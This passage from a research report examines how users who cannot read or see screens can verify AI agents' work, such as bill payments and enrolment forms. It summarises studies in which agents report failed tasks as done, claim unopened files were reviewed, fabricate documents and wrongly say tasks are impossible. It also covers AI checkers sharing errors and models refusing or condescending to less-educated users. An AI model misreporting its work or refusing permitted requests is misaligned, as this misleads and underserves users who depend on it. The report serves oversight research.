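The three-week diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, published in September 2026, used a newer model and covered far more tasks. Its eight blind participants gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word and Excel. The agent ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agent fully completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%.

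The team then ran the same commands through four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet was small enough to be due to chance.

Partly completed commands are the most likely to mislead users. On average, GPT-5 completed 68% of the necessary steps before it went wrong, so much of what a user heard along the way would have been true. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. It put a page number on the right when asked to centre it. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it opened the export menu and chose PDF but never pressed the final Save button.

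Kodandaram and colleagues did not count how often the agent reported these failed tasks as finished, or how often users noticed the failures. But the agent could have accurately reported "I changed the font" or "I chose PDF", and the user would still have had the wrong document or no document. Meena's agent could make similar mistakes, such as filling in every field of the enrolment form but never submitting it, or paying the right bill from the wrong account.

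An agent can also wrongly report that something is impossible. In the diary study, the agent once told a user that Word had no option for custom margins, although it does. To disprove this, the user would have had to find the option herself, which was the job she had given the agent. If Meena's agent tells her that the electricity company doesn't accept instalments, she has no finished work to inspect and little reason to doubt the claim.

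The participants noticed some failures. After the agent repeatedly got advanced formatting wrong in Word, some stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote. All eight used screen readers regularly, so they could open a document and listen to its contents. Some did not let the agent handle banking or passwords, so the study provides little evidence of how well they would have caught a false report of a payment.

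Besides a better success rate, interview participants wanted the agent to ask before important actions, especially those that were hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Participants also wanted help working out what had changed after an action and what they could do next.

A listener can catch some mistakes if the agent reports what has changed instead of just saying "done". If the agent says, "The page number is now at the bottom right," a user who wanted it in the centre can object at once. Meena could likewise object to "1,240 rupees have left your husband's account". This helps when the agent describes a mistake correctly without recognising it as one. It doesn't help if the agent wrongly believes that the money has left.

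### Stronger models still overstate their work

Agents have become much better at operating computers. On OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of desktop tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 85.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.7 (R&D World, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, describes further gains in computer use over the previous Opus model. These scores aren't comparable with the diary study's because the tests use well-formed instructions and a controlled starting point. Still, an agent built on one of these models would probably fail blind users less often than GPT-5 did.

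Fewer failures should mean fewer false reports, but the number also depends on how often the agent admits a failure. Suppose it succeeds on a share *s* of tasks and announces every success, and also announces a share *f* of its failures as successes. The share of its announcements that are true is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

If the agent announces success after every failure (*f* = 1), the probability that an announced success is real equals the agent's overall success rate, *s*, so the announcement adds no information. If it never announces success after a failure (*f* = 0), every announced success is real, even if the agent often fails.

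*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is a good source for *f*. It covers 9,876 simulated customer service conversations about flight changes, returns and phone problems, with eight models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software compared the final state of the system with the correct one, so the result did not depend on what the agent said. When agents failed, their last message claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases, but only 3% of the telecom cases.

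The table applies the formula to these figures and to Peng and colleagues' field study.

| Setting | Tasks done correctly | Correct when the agent announced success |
|---|---|---|
| Field study with TaxyAI | 33% | 39% |
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | Over 99% |

The last column slightly overstates how reliable the airline and retail agents' confirmations were, because Advani set aside failures with an ambiguous closing message. If customers took all of those for success too, the figures would fall to about 85% and 83%. Even so, a confirmation from these agents was much more reliable than one from TaxyAI, but it was still wrong at least one time in ten, which is a lot for someone who has no other way to check.

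The telecom result may be the most important for Meena. In those conversations the simulated customer could operate the phone and see whether it worked, while the airline and retail customers had to rely on what the agent told them. Advani suggests that this ability to check kept false claims rare, but says that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause. If that explanation is right, people who cannot check their agents' work receive more false reports and catch fewer of them.

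The share of failures that models reported as successes also ranged widely, from 13% to 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, had the highest share. It tended to use this reasoning to argue that the task was complete instead of checking whether it was.

Newer models have the same weakness in a different kind of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of its 100 runs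 and admitted it in 13 of those.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Paying a bill is a different task from reviewing files, but Meena's agent makes a similar claim if it says, "I checked, and you have no other unpaid bills." If it never opened the page with the March bill, she will wrongly believe that nothing is overdue.

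Agents overstate their work outside tests too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, 69% of the claims overstated how well the task had gone.

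In one of these cases, an agent reported that it had fixed some missing database tables. The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after that, the agent found that its code was throwing away every instruction it was meant to run. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to clear up a disputed claim. The programmer could easily check the result without relying on the agent, but Meena may not find out about a false result until the electricity company acts.

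Sometimes the evidence is false as well. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not get a document, so they wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and treated it as the original. The invented documents included medical records. If an agent fabricated a receipt this way, Meena's sister could read it to her accurately and both of them would still be misled.

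### What sighted users miss

Users who can see and read the screen may have these problems too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such users, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The agent kept a written record of every step, along with screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could watch it work. One task was to get two side dishes to go with a pizza. A participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the cart on the website held only two. Another task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right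 answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising the record. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Participants did worst when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, rejecting only 39% of the wrong answers, although the tasks differed between the summaries, which may partly explain the low rate.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they didn't catch more of them. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

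Their average confidence in those 11 mistakes also rose, from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. This is weak evidence because there were so few people, but there is a plausible explanation. The marks beside the requirements followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A cheerful chime after a failed payment could likewise give a listener false confidence.

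Software that reviews these records can make the same mistake. *OSReward* (2026) describes a failed run whose record looked like that of a finished task, and several AI judges accepted it.

Being able to read the record protects users much less than it seems to. Sighted users can check elsewhere, such as the cart on the website, but they don't always do so, and they don't always recognise the error when they do. Meena can't check at all without help, which is the part of her problem that comes from not being able to read.

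Noticing one error may not make people more careful about the next. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by true ones. Yet they later trusted an assistant that had made false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. The researchers suspect that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Meena might correct a wrong amount in May and still take the agent's word in June.

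### Stakes, second opinions and self-blame

Some blind people who use AI to describe objects and documents check its answers when the stakes are high. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind and low-vision Americans, who trusted the tools more when less was at stake. One would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. For medication labels and medical reports, participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) wanted a sighted person to confirm the answer or compared several AI tools.

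The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed had developed their own checks. One scanned a tin's barcode and then checked whether the AI's description matched. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. One person hung up and called a human volunteer when the AI was "acting weird" about money or a document.

Checking answers takes effort, and unreliable ones add to it. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 blind users for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026). The users described invented information and contradictory suggestions, which left them with more to verify.

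Most of these checks work because the object being checked, such as a tin, is still there afterwards, but an agent's action may not be safe to repeat. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), blind and low-vision people who did computer tasks themselves often repeated an action to confirm its outcome. That is sensible when opening a menu, but repeating a payment may pay the bill twice. Sakib and colleagues argue that calling a person also comes too late once an agent has submitted a form or confirmed a transaction. They did not observe this happening with agents, but their reasoning is hard to fault.

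Judging by stakes also has a limit, because a user has to suspect that something could be wrong. Some first-time users in *Say It My Way* trusted the system from the start, and one participant assumed the app "would not invent information". *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites an earlier study in which blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition tool's result were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right.

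When something does seem wrong, users may blame themselves. Several of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed put errors down to their own lighting or camera angle. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. This is often a fair guess, since a blurred photograph can cause a wrong answer. But a user who can't see the photograph can't tell whether it or the description is bad, and blaming herself shields the tool from criticism.

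The same thing could easily happen on the phone. If Meena learns that her bill is still unpaid, she may decide that she mumbled the customer number or misunderstood the agent. If she does, she won't complain, and a company that counts complaints to measure errors will think its agent is doing well. Nobody has tested whether users of voice agents blame themselves like this, and six interviews about other tools can only suggest that they do.

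### Adults who cannot read

Nearly all the direct evidence on people who can't see what an agent does comes from blind and low-vision computer users, many of them highly experienced. We found no comparable study of adults with low literacy, so we don't know how often someone like Meena would notice a false report.

The blind participants had some advantages over her. They could often read a finished document with a screen reader, even if it took a while. Several worked with computers for a living. If they mistook failed tasks for finished ones, someone with less software experience is unlikely to do better from the agent's words alone.

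Meena can see, so she may recognise the electricity company's logo or the digits of a familiar amount, and she can show a paper receipt to a neighbour. She also knows roughly how much she usually pays. If the agent reports paying 12,400 rupees, about ten times her usual bill, she can tell something has gone wrong without reading anything. She wouldn't have that clue if a false report gave the usual amount and the right company.

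## Which checks work without reading and without trusting the agent?

If the agent falsely reports that it paid the usual amount to the right company, a check will help Meena only if she can do it herself and it won't fail for the same reason the agent did. She can ask the agent "Are you sure?", but an agent that mistook an error page for a receipt will probably make the same mistake again. The electricity company's website doesn't depend on the agent, but she can't read it.

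### Judging a translation without knowing the language

People who rely on translation software also have to judge output they can't read. For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each person saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. Bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten unsafe.

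Participants judged each translation unaided, then again with one of four aids.

| Aid | What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after | Bad translations caught with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Suspect Spanish words, coloured by severity | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% |
| AI explanation | A short comment in English on the translation's quality | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | The Spanish, translated back into English by software | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
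| Question pairs | Questions in English, each with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% |

Without aids, participants caught 51% of the bad translations, about what they would have caught by guessing at random. Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy.

The highlights probably failed because they marked words in a language the participants didn't know. They could see that a word was suspect, but not what it meant or how it differed from the English. This group also reported the most mental effort.

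The AI explanation was in English, but it gave people a judgement to accept instead of two things to compare. People who used it caught almost as many bad translations as people who used the question pairs, but they also rejected more of the good ones (29% compared with 15%).

Question pairs break the task into small comparisons in a language the participant knows. If the isolation period is 14 days in the original and four in the back-translation, a participant can spot the error without knowing Spanish. Software also coloured the answers that differed, which showed people where to look.

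The group shown question pairs had the highest final accuracy, but it was already ahead before it saw them. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 percentage points against 10.6), and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly in statistical terms. So the experiment is better evidence for letting people compare meanings than for question pairs in particular. Even with question pairs, people would have shared 31% of the bad translations.

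### Question pairs on the phone

Meena is in a similar position to these participants because she knows what she meant but can't read the result. Before the agent submits her maternal health form, a separate program could fetch the draft and ask, "Which district do you live in?" When she says "Jalna", it would tell her, "The form has Jalgaon."

Meena should answer again, because the transcript of her earlier answer may already be wrong. If the program took one answer from the transcript and the other from the form, both would be Jalgaon and would appear to match. Ki and colleagues didn't have this problem because their English originals were correct. On the phone, the only reliable originals are Meena herself and the recording of her voice.

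The program should go through one pair at a time so that she has less to remember. It could cover her district, how many months pregnant she is, her phone number and who will receive her details. For the phone number, she would say a few digits and then hear the same part of the number from the form.

Questions based on what Meena said won't reveal anything the agent added. If the agent ticked a box allowing the programme to share her details with an insurer, those four questions might not reveal it. The program asking the questions should also read out anything important on the form that she never mentioned. "The form lets an insurer see your details. Should that stay or go?" is better than asking whether everything is correct.

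This works only if the program reads the draft held by the health programme, not a summary from the agent. It also needs testing, because participants in the translation experiment could reread both answers as often as they liked.

### A second AI as checker

The program that reads the form could be another AI model. In Morae, OpenAI's GPT-4o carries out the task, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gives an extra description of the result if the user asks. Peng and colleagues tested how well Morae decides when to pause, but that test didn't measure how many errors Gemini catches.

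A blind user can ask for such a check unaided, and so could Meena if the system spoke. It is less clear whether the check would fail when the agent does. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

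Later tests found much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions. That matters for explaining the overlap, but a shared mistake misleads Meena whatever its cause.

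In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families make judgments such as whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that Kohli estimated the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed on the main test, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

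An invented example shows what this could mean for a payment. Suppose the agent and a second model each mistake 10% of failed payments for successful ones. If their errors were independent, the second model would catch nine in ten of the failures the agent missed. But if each misses a share *p* of failures and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With the average correlation Kohli measured, 0.39, both models would miss about 4.5% of failures instead of 1%. The second model misses only 10% of failures overall, but it would miss 45% of those the agent missed, so its agreement is least informative in the cases where Meena most needs it.

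Choosing a model from another family may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used models' internal activity, rather than their written answers, to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. With one method, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families.

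They also describe a test that needs only two questions, one about a claim and one about its opposite, asked separately. A model that accepts both "the bill is paid" and "the bill is unpaid" must be wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It missed the rest because both models answered the two questions consistently but wrongly.

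These experiments used fixed questions rather than real payments. A checker designed for agents can also do much better than a general model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares screenshots with a list of the task's requirements and gives the screenshots more weight than the agent's own claims. It wrongly passed 1% of failed tasks in one set and 8% in another, while an older checker running on an older model wrongly passed 45% and 60%.

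However, the new checker also rejected about a third of the tasks that people considered successful. If 90 of 100 payments had gone through, it would raise about 29 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. After an alarm, someone should therefore check the account before the agent pays again.

A better source of evidence may help more than a second model. If the agent and the checker look at the same misleading page, both can be wrong, even if different companies made them. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an AI judging tasks from screenshots with a program that read the application's stored data. The AI agreed with human judges on 95 of 120 tasks, and the program agreed on 113. Small errors, such as text in the wrong spreadsheet cell, can be easy to miss in a screenshot. For Meena's bill, a simple program that gets her remaining balance from the electricity company could be more useful than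 a very capable model looking at the agent's screen.

### Spoken confirmation from outside

Many shops in India keep a soundbox, a small speaker that announces payments as they arrive, so the shopkeeper doesn't have to trust a success message on the customer's phone. Merchants have typically rented the boxes by the month, according to Business Standard's *Payment firms may drop soundbox rent as UPI merchant charges take shape* (2026). Yadav's *NPCI Unveils UPI Merchant Scheme, QR Codes and Soundboxes Draw Incentives* reports that NPCI plans incentives for soundboxes among small merchants, which may make the boxes more common.

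A soundbox would help Meena if the agent paid a shopkeeper while she stood at the counter. It wouldn't help with the electricity bill, because the speaker is with whoever receives the money. To check that payment, she would need a call from her bank or the electricity company.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it leaves open | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's soundbox | The shop received a certain amount | What the money was for | She hears another customer's payment, or a recording played on a phone |
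| Spoken alert from her bank | How much left her account, and who received it | Whether the company credited it to her bill | A fraudster imitates the bank |
| Electricity company's phone line | How much she still owes | Which account the money came from | The company hasn't recorded the payment yet, or she gives the wrong customer number |
| Call back from the clinic | The programme has her enrolment and the right details | Whether anyone else received them | A stranger imitates the clinic |

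Meena can protect herself from impostors by hanging up and calling a number she saved earlier, perhaps under a picture of the bank's logo. She should never have to give a PIN to hear whether a payment went through. The clinic's caller should ask which district she lives in, not whether she lives in Jalna, because a caller with the wrong record would then notice that her answer doesn't match it. The caller should also confirm that they are speaking to Meena before mentioning the pregnancy.

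An alert can also stop being independent of the agent. If the agent reads Meena's text messages aloud, a written alert from her bank reaches her only through the agent. Something similar could happen to soundboxes. Business Standard's *Sound-based transactions will define digital payments next* (2026) reports that the company ToneTag is turning them into voice-enabled banking assistants, and Business Today's *Can the soundbox become a bank branch?* (2026) describes the same ambition. If one assistant takes the instruction, makes the payment and announces the result, the announcement is no longer a separate check.

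A payment that never happened is the hardest failure to notice. No money moves, so the bank doesn't ring Meena, and she has to notice that the call never came. The agent should tell her beforehand when to expect the call, for instance, "If your bank hasn't rung by six, ring them, because the bill may not be paid." The clinic should also give her a date, so that she can tell a failed enrolment from a slow one.

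### People as checkers

Blind and low-vision people often ask a sighted person when the stakes are high or a task requires accuracy or security, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). If they compare several AI apps instead, disagreement is a useful sign of a possible error, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the models share errors.

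Adding another person as a checker may help more than adding another model. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But when Rosset and colleagues showed human checkers their system's verdict and reasoning, the checkers changed about 17% of their judgements. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the system had identified something the checkers had missed.

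Having a helper read Meena the agent's own report does very little to verify what the agent did. Her sister should look at the electricity company's record or the bank statement instead, and Meena should ask what it shows before saying what the agent told her. Her sister has to read the record to answer "Who got the money, and how much?", but if Meena asks "It says 1,240, doesn't it?", she may simply agree.

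Meena might also not know what to ask. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), blind and low-vision people listened to descriptions of 3D models and asked questions about them. They got a general impression of the models, but often couldn't specify a change because they didn't know about the features it involved. A helper should therefore read out the same items every time, such as the payee, customer number, amount, date and any balance still due.

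The agent also shouldn't assume that human help is always available or welcome. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), ChatGPT advised a blind participant to "ask someone nearby", and the participant wondered whether this advice might make blind people feel dismissed. A helper can cheat the user, so the person who checks a payment shouldn't be the one who set it up.

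### Time to undo a mistake

These checks take time, and they prevent a loss only if Meena can still stop or reverse the action when the answer arrives. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier agent, CowPilot, that paused during a task so the user could step in. They also suggest ending a task with a prompt such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" Someone who can inspect the document can answer that at once, but Meena can't answer a similar question about a payment until her bank calls or her sister comes home.

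The length of the undo period should therefore depend on how long the check takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside check reaches Meena within an hour half the time and within a day 90% of the time, and that she then recognises 80% of wrong payments. Holding each payment for an hour would stop 40% of the wrong ones, and holding it for a day would stop 72%. With the day-long hold, the agent would have to start a day earlier to avoid paying the bill late.

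The bank should hold the money and take any order to cancel, since an agent that has misreported a payment may also misreport cancelling it. The bank also needs a rule for when Meena doesn't respond. It could let her usual bill go through, because she shouldn't lose her electricity over a missed call. For a large payment to someone new, it would be safer to cancel.

Some acts cannot be undone, such as sending Meena's health details to the wrong person, so she should go through the question pairs before the agent submits the form. The programme could also seal the form for a day and let staff open it only after she confirms the enrolment by phone.

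### The missing comparison

No published trial seems to have compared these checks among people who cannot read. Researchers could recruit adults with low literacy who already pay bills by phone and give everyone the same agent. One group would hear only the agent's confirmation, and each other group would also get a second AI, spoken question pairs, a call from the bank or a helper with a fixed list. Participants would know that some reports might be false and that they wouldn't lose any money.

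The false reports should include payments that never left the account, payments to the wrong customer number and misleading receipt pages, because each check is likely to miss different ones. The main result would be the share of false reports that people caught while they could still stop or correct the payment. Researchers should also count false alarms, repeated payments and the time each check took. If each person faced one false report, the study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 40% to 60%. When the check is a second AI, researchers would also need to measure how many of the agent's own mistakes it caught, because it could be accurate overall and still be fooled by the same things as the agent.

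## Do the safeguards shut out the people they protect?

A check that stops mistakes can also stop things the user wanted. If Meena understands the maternal health programme but stumbles over a question about it, a strict agent won't enrol her. The risk with a lax agent is that it may enrol her in something she would have refused. Supporters of strict checks worry most about people bound to something they didn't want, while critics worry about people who are denied a service they wanted because they failed the check.

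### Why the research rule doesn't carry over

*Enrolling Subjects Who Are Legally Blind, Illiterate, or Cannot Talk or Write*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, tells medical researchers to turn away people whose understanding is in doubt: "If you doubt the subject's consent comprehension, do not enroll the subject".

This rule makes sense for most trials, because people who don't join usually lose little. Nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, and they normally keep the care they already had. But a maternal health programme exists to help the women who enrol. If the agent turns Meena away, she misses the advice, and if it won't pay her bill, the company eventually cuts off her electricity.

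When an agent refuses to act because Meena failed a test, it overrules her decision to say yes. Bromwich argued that a mistaken refusal intrudes on nobody, but she had in mind people who refuse for themselves.

### Who would fail

A pass mark could exclude most of the people it applies to. In *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, Addissie, Abay and colleagues (2016) tested how well pregnant women in northern Ethiopia understood a study of HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, about twelve days after they had agreed to join it. Only four of the 85 women who had heard the standard explanation scored at least 75%, compared with 49 of the 114 who had heard a revised one. The researchers didn't exclude anyone for a low score, but a 75% pass mark would have excluded 95% of the women who heard the standard explanation and 57% of those who heard the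 revised one.

Some of the questions hardly mattered to the women's decision, such as whether staff had told them who was funding the study, but others mattered a great deal, such as whether they could stop at any time. Only 20% of the women who had heard the standard explanation knew they could, compared with 82% of the others. A test during the conversation would probably have excluded fewer women, since they would have had less time to forget.

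Both explanations took about ten minutes. For the revised one, the researchers first found out what worried local people, then used familiar words, shorter sentences and concrete examples, and invited questions after each section. They also replaced the signature with spoken agreement, because signing a form made people very uncomfortable. With the revised explanation, 89% of the women approached agreed to join, compared with 81% with the original. However, the researchers randomised only two districts, one to each version, and the women in them differed in other ways, so the new explanation may not account for the whole increase.

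Checks can also exclude some groups much more than others. *The reality of informed consent* describes a study in which 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. A check on that fact alone would have excluded about four in five rural participants.

FormBharo ends the call when an essential answer is missing, and this rule can exclude callers too. For Dalmia and colleagues, the essential answers are the caller's district, whether she is pregnant, and either how far along she is or her child's name and date of birth. Pregnant women must therefore answer three questions and new mothers four. If each question had an independent 3% chance of going unanswered, an invented figure, the rule would cut off nearly 9% of pregnant women and more than 11% of new mothers.

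### Minutes, witnesses and dignity

Suppose a programme enrols 100,000 women a year through six-minute calls. Adding three test questions that take 90 seconds per call would use 2,500 hours of the women's time. Having a witness on every six-minute call would take 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time jobs. If the witness were a health worker, the agent would save very little work, since she could have filled in the form herself.

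Even people who want a service may not have time for the safeguards. When researchers in the Gambia invited 347 people in a malaria trial to join their study of consent methods, 26 declined, mostly because demands at home left them no time to wait. A phone check would be much shorter than those sessions, but Meena may not have time even for that if she is using a borrowed phone.

A witness or helper at the enrolment also learns that Meena is pregnant, perhaps before she has told her family. If she must bring someone she knows, she may decide not to enrol. Letting her choose a stranger on a public helpline instead would reduce this problem, though a recording of the call could still reveal her pregnancy.

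The indignity of being tested is harder to measure. Meena has to explain herself to a machine before it will spend her own money, when literate customers can just tap "Pay". Supporters of testing can reply that literate customers had a chance to read the screen. That is a good reason to give Meena a clear explanation and a chance to correct mistakes, but a weaker reason to refuse her instructions until she passes. The service could at least ask everyone who phones the same questions, so that nobody has to identify herself as illiterate.

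These drawbacks should be compared with those of the current process. Health workers enrol women one at a time, and Dalmia and colleagues cite research showing that paperwork already takes up much of their day. The workers enter the same information repeatedly, in apps and on paper, for dozens of overlapping reporting systems. The number of women who enrol therefore depends more on how much time the workers have than on how many women need the programme. A health worker may notice confusion that an agent would miss, but a hurried one may skip the explanation.

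Delay also harms the people who need a service. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who had built or run eight AI services. One was PROMPTS, a text-message service that answers questions from about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Its team trained its own model for poorly supported African languages instead of waiting for commercial models to improve. A developer said that waiting a year would have meant "hundreds of thousands of moms that may not have had their questions answered".

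### Worse answers for people with less schooling

Loosening the checks would help Meena less if the agent also gave her worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They asked each question either alone or after a short biography of the supposed user. In one experiment, pairs of biographies differed only in education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

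| Supposed user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, little schooling | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did much worse when given the biography of an Iranian with little schooling, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of education.

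Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one of their examples, which would matter in a maternal health service, Claude would not tell a villager with little schooling when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for other users.

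All three models date from early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A language model also wrote many of the biographies, some of which were caricatures in broken English. Still, the results suggest that a service could make its model's answers worse by storing the note "this user is illiterate" and passing it to the model. A safer note would be "speak slowly and repeat amounts", which gives the model the instructions it needs without describing the user's education.

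More recent work finds smaller differences. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 downloadable models 5,000 writing requests that another model had translated from Chinese into English of varying fluency. Requests were rated on a four-point scale for features such as vocabulary and spelling, and for each extra point a request earned on one of these features, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to give less organised replies to poorly organised requests.

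Writing in one's own language doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. An AI judge scored the answers, but a bias against Hindi doesn't seem to explain the gap between Hindi and English, because English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

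However, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no overall gap between Persian and English when four models answered engineering questions. The shared mathematical notation may have helped. Even so, up to a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong when the language changed. Equal average accuracy wouldn't help Meena if the model got her question wrong only in Marathi.

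### What changes when a model hears the voice

Models that process audio directly can also respond to how a person sounds. In a March 2026 study by Holtermann and colleagues, which used 1,370 recordings, models on average stereotyped more when they heard a voice than when they read a gendered name. The odds ratio for stereotyped descriptions rose by about 12% for occupations and 15% for adjectives, averaged across models. Models that were better at recognising gender also stereotyped more.

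Pitch explained much of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-stereotyped occupation for 50% of the lowest-pitched voices and 68% of the highest-pitched. In the test with adjectives, artificially lowering the high voices left no significant difference between the two groups.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested how a speaker's accent affects the help she gets from a model, rather than how the model labels her. The study used cloned voices with six English accents to ask three models the same questions, and collected 2,880 answers. An AI judge rated the answers for helpfulness, giving an average of 3.15 out of 5 to those for Eastern European women's voices and 3.62 to those for southern British women's voices. The models were about equally polite to all the voices, but poorly rated answers tended to be short and generic. Meena might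 never notice that she was getting less help, because a polite, vague answer doesn't sound like a refusal.

The overall effect of accent was not statistically significant in the judge's scores. Eighteen human raters' scores did differ significantly by accent, but they ranked the answers to Indian-accented speakers highest, so the study doesn't suggest that speakers with unfamiliar accents always get worse help. The study used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker. *VIBE* (2026) found that accent affected models' answers most when the models gave advice, and found the same pattern in a second set of recordings.

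Transcribing speech first would remove most of these cues, but also any sign of fear. Designers could therefore run a separate check for distress on the audio and give only the transcript to the model that answers questions.

Telling people that a system infers personal traits from their voice could also drive them away. Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults, and 43.6% said they would avoid such a system. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%). The researchers recruited participants online, so the survey doesn't show how many people like Meena would object.

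### Patients who may not know about the AI

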